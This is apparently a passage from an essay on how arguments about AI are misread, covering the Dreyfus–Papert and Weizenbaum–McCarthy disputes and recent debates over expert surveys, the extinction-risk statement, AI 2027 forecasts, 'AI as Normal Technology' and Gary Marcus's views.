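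A better test would compare the same people's answers on whether AGI is possible or likely and whether governments should ban it. The AAAI survey came close. In it, 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and 70% did not back a halt to AGI research. If everyone had answered both questions, at least 46% (76 + 70 − 100) doubted scaling without backing a halt, and at most 30% both doubted scaling and wanted a halt. Doubt and opposition would then be clearly different positions among AI researchers. But respondents chose their topics, so the two percentages may describe partly different groups. We also can't tell from the totals whether doubters were more or less likely than others to want a halt.

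A 2013 experiment by Shtulman and Tong, which Shtulman and Phillips describe, provides some evidence about individuals. College-educated adults judged whether extraordinary events were possible, such as bringing back an extinct species, and whether extraordinary acts were permissible, such as cleaning a toilet with an American flag. Those who judged more of the events possible also judged more of the acts permissible, even after Shtulman and Tong allowed for how easily each person felt disgust. Their reasons for the two kinds of judgment were also related. Some looked for a principle that the event or act would violate, while others looked for circumstances in which it could or should happen.

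So a correlation in an AI poll would be hard to interpret. If people who called AGI impossible also tended to want a ban, they might be sliding from one claim to the other, or they might be people who look for violated principles in everything. The opposite correlation would be just as ambiguous, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to want a ban and could reach that view without confusing the two claims.

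An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell half the participants that a superintelligence would cure most diseases and the other half that it would probably kill everyone, and then ask both groups whether such a machine could ever exist. The consequences have no bearing on that question, so if the second group answered "no" more often, this would be good evidence that Turing's objection was influencing their answers. Asking whether the machine will *arrive* by 2050 would be a mistake, because participants could reasonably think that governments are more likely to stop a deadly machine than a helpful one.

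### Who gains from the confusion

Some people also benefit from confusing the claims. Suppose legislators propose that AI companies pay for expensive safety tests. A company could argue that the tests would cost more than the harm they prevent, but it would then have to estimate the harm, and others could dispute its figures. Calling superintelligence science fiction is much easier. If the legislators believe that, they have no reason to discuss how large the risk is, how good the tests are or who should pay.

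Opponents of the industry can have the same motive for a different reason. They may feel that admitting AGI is possible helps to advertise it, as the AI Now Institute says people who warn of extinction have done. Cushman similarly suggests that people avoid calling a wrong act possible because it might then seem tempting. Someone who wants investors to stop funding AGI would also find it convenient if AGI were impossible, since the money would then certainly be wasted.

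Calling the technology inevitable helps people who want to sell it. A customer who believes AGI is coming whatever anyone does will ask how soon to buy, and may stop asking whether it is a good idea. The claim also protects the seller from criticism, because it makes it easy to forget that a single company could still refuse to take part.

People who want a ban have a motive to exaggerate how soon superintelligence will arrive, because voters and politicians pay more attention to a danger three years away than to one thirty years away. They have no motive to call it inevitable, since a ban would then be pointless. A company might want investors to think AGI is close and regulators to think it is distant. Comparing what the same speaker tells each audience, using the same definition of AGI and the same date, is one way to check.

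A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Turing could reasonably answer the "Heads in the Sand" objection by explaining why people find it attractive, because the objection offers no evidence that machines can't think. The same answer wouldn't work against Lucas, because he gave an argument, and its quality doesn't depend on what he wanted to be true. A chief executive's interest in selling AI doesn't refute a forecast of AGI by 2029 either, but it is a reason not to take the executive's word for it and to look for evidence from people who gain nothing from the answer.

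## How did early critics and AI researchers misread each other?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A few years later the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Simon and Allen Newell ran there. According to Brey (2001), RAND found Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist on its staff.

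In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties. A chess program written by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a program that translated well. Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists, who learned to distil quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

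He blamed the difficulties on the way digital computers handle information. He argued that people can keep countless facts at the edge of their awareness and leave a word's meaning vague until they need to settle it, whereas a computer needs separate, explicit facts. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A computer that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

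### Papert's three theses

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on robots at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, found three separate assertions in Dreyfus's writing and asked readers to keep them apart:

1. There is a limit, somewhere, to what digital computers can achieve even in principle.
2. AI research has stagnated.
3. For tasks such as chess, translation and recognizing faces, the limit is not far beyond what programs can already do.

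Papert replied to the argument about horse racing that people overlook things too. Anyone who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. The argument therefore shows at most that no computer is infallible, but the researchers Dreyfus was criticizing wanted only ordinary human competence. Papert added that a limit is of no use to researchers unless they know where it is. Some limits, such as the inability to draw a round square, apply to people as well as computers.

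He complained that Dreyfus's charge of stagnation relied mostly on a 1963 anthology of early papers. He also thought outsiders could mistake maturity for stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s a metallurgist could make an important contribution without being able to build or fly one. Someone who judged AI projects only by the intelligence of each finished program would miss that kind of progress.

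Dreyfus claimed that programs had stopped improving, and he relied on this to argue that they were probably close to the most that digital computers could do. Papert objected that Dreyfus never considered how small the computers were. A program might fail because no computer can do the task, but it might also fail because it contains errors or because its computer has too little memory. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better.

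### When one method fails

Papert's most serious charge was that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem could not be solved. Dreyfus argued, for example, that computers would take too long to search enormous lists. Papert pointed out that this is true only of a computer that reads every item in turn. Nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. Programmers had similar ways to avoid reading a whole list.

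Dreyfus also thought that computers would go round in circles when they tried to interpret language. The meaning of each word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Here *x* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *x*, but adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Dreyfus saw a similar circle in chess, where a player has to know which pieces are in danger to judge a threat of checkmate, and has to know about such threats to judge which pieces are in danger. But programmers often define a thing partly in terms of itself. For example, they can define the factorial of *n* as *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. The calculation ends because the numbers get smaller until they reach 0, whose factorial is defined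 as 1.

These examples show that Dreyfus had not proved his point, but not that anyone could write a program that understood ordinary language. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. Dreyfus was more careful elsewhere in his report, where he wrote that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever shortcuts might approximate human results, and that only experiments could show how close they would get.

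Papert's accusation that Dreyfus had no sense of scale was better supported. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With five choices at each move, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need three years to choose one move.

Papert cited his own work with Marvin Minsky as an example of how to study the limits of computers properly. They studied simple programs that combine local measurements to recognize a whole shape. They proved that such programs cannot do certain things, and found to their surprise that they can do others. This work became their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Many readers then took limits on one simple kind of neural network to be limits on all neural networks, the same mistake Papert had found in Dreyfus.

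### The chess game

Dreyfus wrote in his 1965 report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with those words as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

Papert noticed that "No program can" in the sentence may mean either that there is no such program yet or that there could never be one. In Kratzer's terms, the background is either the programs of 1965 or everything that programmers might ever write. Dreyfus printed the whole sentence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) to show which he had meant. It starts with "Still" and ends by saying that the world championship is only two years away, a reference to Simon's deadline. Dreyfus was right about that sentence,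 and the newsletter quoted him unfairly.

Papert was right, though, to follow up by asking whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. A report on the programs of 1965 has no force as criticism unless it also implies something about the programs of 1967, and Dreyfus did use their weakness as evidence that the limit was near. He went further in the 1972 book, writing that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving and that "given the limitations of digital computers this is just what one would expect". He based this forecast on a claim about what such computers can ever do.

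The researchers changed their claims under pressure too. Simon had said that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. In 1966, a year before the deadline, Papert defended this as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future", according to the transcript that Dreyfus quotes. This was a much weaker claim, because a goal can be possible without anyone reaching it on time.

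Dreyfus also misread what the researchers had written. He accused Simon of publishing an article in 1962 that announced a brilliant chess program and implied that the prediction had almost come true. As Papert explained, the article described experiments in which people followed a set of rules for finding good moves, and Simon called the rules a "program" only by analogy. Dreyfus repeated the accusation in 1972, four years after Papert's memo, in a book that thanks Papert for his help. Dreyfus also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that the programs "commit absurdities" when they go wrong.

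### What Dreyfus thought was possible

Many readers thought Dreyfus was saying that no machine could ever be intelligent. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books described him as listing features of human thought that "could not conceivably be reproduced or imitated by a computer". But in the preface to the same book, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as seeing "no reason why, in principle, one could not construct" an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. Dreyfus thought the interesting question was whether anyone could make such a robot with a digital computer. In his 1965 report, he had already looked forward to intelligent machines of another kind "in the long run".

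Papert knew that Dreyfus was ruling out intelligence only in digital computers, not in all computers, because he quoted a passage in which Dreyfus says so. Later in the memo, he distinguished four barriers to building a robot. A "Turing Barrier" is something no finite machine can do, and the others are lack of theory, lack of money and lack of talented people. Papert wrote that "Dreyfusians" saw a Turing Barrier. That is roughly fair for digital computers, the only kind AI researchers used, but it omits the other machines that Dreyfus didn't rule out.

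Even Dreyfus's claim about digital computers is less absolute than it looks. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, and he treated the brain as such a system. He thought simulating the brain was impossible in practice, because nobody knew its equations and solving them would take far too long. When he then argued for a limit in principle, he assumed that programmers would have to give the computer explicit facts and rules, so that part of his argument applies only to that method.

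Dreyfus did sometimes separate the claims. Near the end of the 1965 report he asked whether a complete analysis of intelligent behaviour into separate, definite operations was possible, and whether an approximate one was probable, and he answered no to both. But in 1972 he wrote that the human way of dealing with a situation is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". Something unprogrammable in principle can't be programmed with any technique, but a claim about the techniques conceivable in 1972 leaves open that someone might later invent a better one. Readers could therefore find support in the wording for either an impossibility claim or a forecast.

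### What later AI showed

The claim that AI had stagnated was the best supported at the time. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". A year later Newell and a colleague retired the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had hoped would solve problems of all kinds. The mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who surveyed AI for the British government's research council, also agreed with Dreyfus, as Dreyfus pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Papert was too quick to write "There is no stagnation", though he was right that chess programs were improving.

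The claim that the limit was near proved wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so Papert had been right to ask what a much bigger computer could do. Simon was wrong about the date, but that was not evidence that computers would soon reach a limit.

The claim about a limit in principle is harder to judge. In 1972 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four types. He called one type "totally intractable" for digital computers. It included guessing riddles and translating natural language, and his table gives "None" as the kind of program that could do them. Language models now do both on digital computers, so as a claim about what digital computers can do, the thesis is false for some of his own main examples.

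Hubert Dreyfus's argument has held up much better as a criticism of one method. In a later essay, he and Stuart Dreyfus described two schools of AI research, one based on logic and symbols that stand for features of the world, and the other on statistics and simulated neurons that learn. The programs Hubert attacked in the 1960s mostly belonged to the first school. Programmers tried for decades to write down the rules of translation and never got very good results, whereas today's systems learn from huge numbers of examples. Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that he was arguing only against attempts to program a fully formed adult intelligence, and that whether a "child computer" could learn its way to intelligence was a question beyond the psychology and technology of the time. He doubted that it could, but he left the question open, which few readers would have guessed from the title *What Computers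 Can't Do*.

### McCarthy's list

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and he had been disturbed that people responded to it as if it understood them. He thought it was sterile to argue about whether machines could surpass people in general intelligence. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, drafted a hostile review that listed the book's main points. The first was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, and the second was that computers should not be programmed to do certain tasks.

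In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) rejected McCarthy's first charge by quoting page 210 of his own book, where he wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. McCarthy had also accused him of thinking that researchers should give up on any problem they hadn't solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum replied that he had written the opposite, namely that it would be wrong to argue from "our present ignorance" alone that something is impossible for computers.

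Weizenbaum agreed that one item on McCarthy's list of the book's main points, that there are tasks computers should not do, was "genuinely a main point". If the book had a single main point, he said, it was that no one way of seeing the world, including science, religion and the comparison of people with computers, is enough to understand it. McCarthy had mistaken Weizenbaum's criticism of computers for doubt about what they could do, and had wrongly put a claim of impossibility first on the list.

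### Why the misreading was tempting

McCarthy had some basis for attributing the impossibility claim to Weizenbaum. A few pages after saying that he could put no bound on a computer's intelligence, Weizenbaum argued that this intelligence must always be *alien* to ours in some human affairs. He reasoned that a computer would learn from its own experience of the world, which would necessarily differ from a human's. A computer might therefore know more law than any judge but never understand from experience what it is like to be a child or to lose a parent.

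These two claims are compatible, because one is about how intelligent a computer could become and the other is about what it could understand. But the words "always" and "necessarily" imply impossibility. If reasoning "as powerfully as humans" includes reasoning about grief and family life, McCarthy's summary exaggerates something Weizenbaum did say.

The moral argument also made the misreading easier. Weizenbaum opposed psychotherapy by computer, and a reader could think he did so because a computer can't understand its patients. If that were his only reason, the moral claim would fail as soon as somebody built a computer that could, and McCarthy would have been right to attack the claim about understanding first.

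In his response, though, Weizenbaum said that his basic objection was to the treatment's effect on patients. He compared it with surgery, where a surgeon has to think of the patient as an object while cutting, but some surgeons come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this would do too much harm to human culture even if their symptoms went away. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but does harm in the process.

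This objection doesn't depend on what computers can understand. A patient might feel like an object, or feel perfectly well, after talking to a computer, whether or not it understood anything. Researchers could learn a good deal about this by asking patients how they saw themselves before and after treatment. But Weizenbaum thought the harm would *necessarily* follow, which that kind of evidence couldn't show, and he gives little support for this in his response beyond the comparison with surgeons.

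### How others read the same book

Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, McCarthy's colleagues at Stanford, worked together on a program that helped chemists identify molecules. They reviewed Weizenbaum's book in the same year and disagreed about what kind of book it was.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, read it as a book about morality. He summarized its argument in three steps:

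1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The summary shows how an impossibility claim can be a premise of a moral argument without being its conclusion. McCarthy wanted to dispute step 2 of the argument, but Buchanan thought step 1 needed more work. He noted that people *should* sometimes be anonymous, as they are when they vote. He also pointed out that it might still be right to use computers for some of these tasks even if they never match every human ability. If only complete human understanding were good enough, the worst human decision-maker would be preferable to the best possible program.

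Buchanan was more troubled by Weizenbaum's suggestion that people should sometimes stop dangerous research without having to explain why. He argued that legislators and the public can't make informed decisions if scientists won't give reasons. They disagreed about how to justify a moral claim, and no discovery about computers would settle that.

Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, an email to McCarthy containing a review for the *New York Times*, read Weizenbaum as predicting that computers would "NEVER" match human creative imagination to any significant degree. Lederberg considered this an article of personal faith that science couldn't test until there was some tangible progress. He also thought such claims do harm. Biologists had once held that chemistry could not explain how cells reproduce, and he blamed that view for long delays in discovering the structure of DNA, which turned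 out to be remarkably simple.

Lederberg did notice that the book contained more than a prediction. He wrote that Weizenbaum "oscillates" between belittling AI, dismay at people's faith in it, and concern about its abuse if it succeeded. For example, Weizenbaum doubted that computers would be able to interpret speech, but warned that governments would use computers that could to listen to telephone calls. The doubt and the warning are consistent, and speech recognition was later developed.

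Lederberg found only one argument in the book persuasive, which was that understanding people takes a lifetime of being human and of having "shared love". He then wrote that it was "unlikely and undesirable" for machines to have that privilege. He gave no separate reasons for the two adjectives, although he needed a forecast to support "unlikely" and a moral argument to support "undesirable".

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, separated technical objections from moral ones more carefully. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), he warned scientists against thinking that descriptions of the world directly imply what people ought to do. He agreed with Weizenbaum that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer. But he thought this made a computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or judge for technical rather than moral reasons, just as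 a human psychiatrist who shared no culture with a patient would be unsuitable. On this view, the objection would disappear if somebody bridged the gulf.

### The debate that McCarthy proposed

McCarthy (1976) replied two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, complaining that Weizenbaum often asserted something in one place and the contrary in another, so that he could always find a quotation to defend himself. This is a fair complaint about a book that is hard to summarize. But it doesn't support the first item on McCarthy's list, because the passage about alien intelligence doesn't contradict the one on page 210.

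McCarthy answered the claim that computers can't understand people by citing people who are both deaf and blind. Their experience is very different from other people's, but they develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This shows that a mind can make up for much missing experience. It is weaker evidence about computers, because deaf and blind people have human bodies and needs and usually grew up in families, and Weizenbaum could reply that these are the experiences that matter.

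McCarthy then proposed a public debate at MIT, and his list of questions was much better than his list of main points. The questions included whether it is "impossible for a computer to understand humans" and whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine" for testing its benefits and side effects. He was now asking whether computers can understand, which Weizenbaum had actually doubted, instead of how powerfully they can reason.

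The condition about medical precautions also improved the moral question by setting aside the worry that the treatment might not work. The remaining question was whether anything would be wrong with a treatment that did work. Weizenbaum could have answered that it would still change how patients saw themselves, and McCarthy could have asked whether careful testers would count that as a side effect. They could have had that argument without agreeing on what computers could ever understand.

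In 1976, neither Weizenbaum nor McCarthy wanted anyone to build a computer psychotherapist. McCarthy wrote that there was no such program he would support, and that the work was premature until people understood mental processes better. That understanding would have removed his objection, but not Weizenbaum's.

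## How are today's arguments about AI misread?

### "More than 25 years" becomes "no threat"

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was a survey of the 193 fellows of the AAAI, the society whose members doubted scaling in 2025, and 80 of them replied. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and reported that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

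Etzioni's survey asked for a date and had no question about threats, but his headline presented the answers as a judgment about danger. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he was one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, because the worst of them are decades away. They pointed to an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked about effects. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

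Dafoe and Russell also joked that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would have been wrong too, because people can expect something to happen without believing that nobody could prevent it.

Another problem with the 92.5% is that it combines people who think superintelligence will come after 2041 with people who think it will never come. A fellow might have chosen "never" because they thought superintelligence was impossible, or because they expected governments to forbid it. And since each person could pick only one answer, somebody who gave superintelligence a 40% chance within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni could fairly have concluded that few fellows expected superintelligence soon, which is a reason to put off some precautions, but not that they thought it would be safe.

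### A risk above zero becomes a danger close at hand

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Bill Gates, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

The sentence makes a normative claim about priorities and assumes that the risk isn't zero. It gives no probability or date, and it doesn't oppose building anything. In *VET*, a paper on how Americans talk about AI, Morris (2026) writes that some signatories may only have wanted policymakers to know there was some risk of serious harm, perhaps over a very long time. Morris adds that the media nevertheless ran headlines implying that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

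Her example is a report by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, headlined "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The headline is fairly accurate, but it gives no date or probability. Many readers probably assumed an early date, because people don't usually issue joint warnings about things that might happen in 200 years.

A signatory didn't need to think extinction was likely. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction this century means an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. Someone who reasons from expected losses could therefore call the risk a global priority while being 99% confident that extinction won't happen by then. Other signatories do think the danger is large. Morris quotes estimates from Hinton of 10%, 20% and even 50%, yet she writes that stories of AI doom may lead the public to overestimate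 "extremely low-probability events". She is substituting her own forecast for the signatories' forecasts.

Critics of the statement also feared it would draw attention away from the harm AI already does. But Morris cites a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about AI causing extinction made people more afraid of extinction but did not seem to make them less concerned about other risks.

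### A scenario becomes a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. It has two endings, one where people slow down and one where they race. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the story. US Vice President JD Vance read it, and Prospect magazine counted Kokotajlo among the "AI prophets".

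The AI 2027 team called its scenario "one of many possible futures". Scott Alexander, a member of the team, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether they really expected things to move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning they thought about four in five futures would be slower. Eli Lifland, another member, said on the podcast AXRP, in *50* (2026), that each specific detail is unlikely on its own. Even if each detail were likely, a long story would almost certainly get at least one wrong, just as the probabilities of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps multiply to a very small chance.

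The year in the title was the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is the end of 2029.

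By November 2025 the medians had moved later, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported this. The *Guardian*'s story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project team complained that some of these articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the old mode with the new median. The table shows how much that comparison exaggerates the change. The medians are for "strong AGI", meaning AI that is at least as good as the best people at virtually everything people can do.

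| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 | Actual change | Apparent change from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | 4 years | 8 years |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years | 6 years |

The journalists weren't entirely to blame. The team admits that it didn't report its old medians very prominently, and it had put 2027 in the title. It gave Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote from the start, but explained the difference in the introduction only in November 2025. The team also writes on the page that the goal is "predictive accuracy", so readers were right to treat the scenario as a forecast of some kind, but wrong to treat the most likely year as the only one.

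A scenario can be tested by its pace as well as its date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed the AI 2027 scenario described, on the measures they could quantify. They later raised this to about 75%. The median forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

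On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, from which they calculated that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. About a week after the update, Croxton (2026) reported in the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" marks the early end of a range, but readers can easily miss this if they take "may" to mean "probably will".

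The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although the team behind it wants such a slowdown. In July the team had published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios first reported in *First look* (2026). The team recommends 2040 as a date, while 2027 is what it expects if nobody follows the recommendation. Someone who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* might wrongly think that the team had changed its forecast by 13 years.

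### "Normal" becomes "impossible", or merely "unimportant"

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They wrote that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Using one slogan for all three claims makes them hard to dispute separately. Evidence that AI is spreading faster than electricity did would count against the prediction, but it might still be wise to treat AI like other technologies.

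The word "normal" also led to confusion and objections. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A participant in a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objected that the phrase makes people think of smartphones and autocorrect. Audrey Watters, who criticizes the use of AI in education, rejects the label in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, apparently because readers took it to predict that AI would stop improving.

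Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI improves rapidly. A new ability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws may have to change. Better AI doesn't remove those delays. Whether a new model is disappointing or brilliant is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

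The AI Futures Project read the essay differently. Its reply lists six theses to refute, including "that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Narayanan and Kapoor had written that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, especially across species. They said that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

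The reply borrows from the parody about supersized machines and adds its own example. There may be no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, because a comparison can be vague in close cases and still be obvious in extreme ones. The team also responded to the suggestion that people are already near the limit in forecasting. They replied that each generation of forecasters has beaten the last, and that nothing suggests the current champions won't be beaten too.

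Narayanan and Kapoor said that Alexander, whom they treat as the reply's author, "mostly talks past us". He had pointed out that people did not evolve to forecast elections, so they are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor define human ability to include people's tools, not just their biology. Those tools now include AI, so better AI also raises the human level that a machine would have to beat. That definition makes their prediction much easier to believe, but much less reassuring to anyone who has to compete without the tools.

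But the AI Futures team had read them more or less correctly on superintelligence itself. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor list among their basic premises "that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Incoherence and impossibility are different objections, as Weizenbaum's remark about ill-framed disputes showed, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which objection applies to which definition. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

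The AI Futures team also tried to infer a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor had never made. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities. It compares predicting what comes after advanced AI to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The team inferred a delay of 50 to 100 years from this comparison, but openly said it was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor think such dates are meaningful only to people who already share the other side's worldview, and they call their own view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

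In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by authors from both sides. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They defined strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", able to learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They said that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that the world will not be normal at all if anyone builds and deploys it within a decade.

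Narayanan and Kapoor are making a claim about probability, not saying that every very capable machine is impossible. They think strong AGI could come only through a long process of trial and error in the real world, so they expect that for at least 50 years people will do many jobs better than AI. The others expected AGI to come from automating AI research, which needs much less contact with the outside world.

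Both sides also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them. They agreed on these points despite a disagreement of several decades about AGI, each for its own reasons.

The shared forecasts have held up less well. All the authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, which is hard to reconcile with what Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote a year later. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That is difficult to defend after the proofs of 2026, at least for mathematics.

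### Doubt about one method becomes doubt about AGI

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticized neural networks for decades. His best-known article is "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022), and Morris quotes more recent titles, such as "Turns out Generative AI was a scam". People often assume he thinks AGI will never arrive.

Marcus doubts that language models, or larger versions of them, will lead to AGI. He thinks AI needs to combine networks that learn with methods that store knowledge explicitly and reason with it by logical rules, as the programs of Dreyfus's day did. He has said many times that he expects AGI to come eventually by some such route. His doubt is close to what 76% of respondents told the AAAI, and that answer doesn't make them all disbelievers in AGI.

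Marcus makes dated forecasts too. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra has since done something very like the translation test for the Navier–Stokes proof. If AI passed the other tests by 2029, Marcus would be wrong about the date. Whether he was also wrong about the method would depend on how the machine worked. Some recent systems join a language model to a program that checks each step of a proof by strict rules. Marcus could reasonably say that he asked for this kind of combination, and his opponents could say that the language model did the hard part.

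Marcus's titles encourage the misreading. A reader who sees a wall, a scam and a bubble in successive headlines will probably not remember that the wall is a limit on only one approach to AI. "Scam" is an accusation about how companies sell their products, and a bubble can burst while the technology goes on improving, as the internet did after 2000. Nor does Marcus treat AI as harmless. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he urged the US Senate to regulate AI.

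### Sorting people with VET

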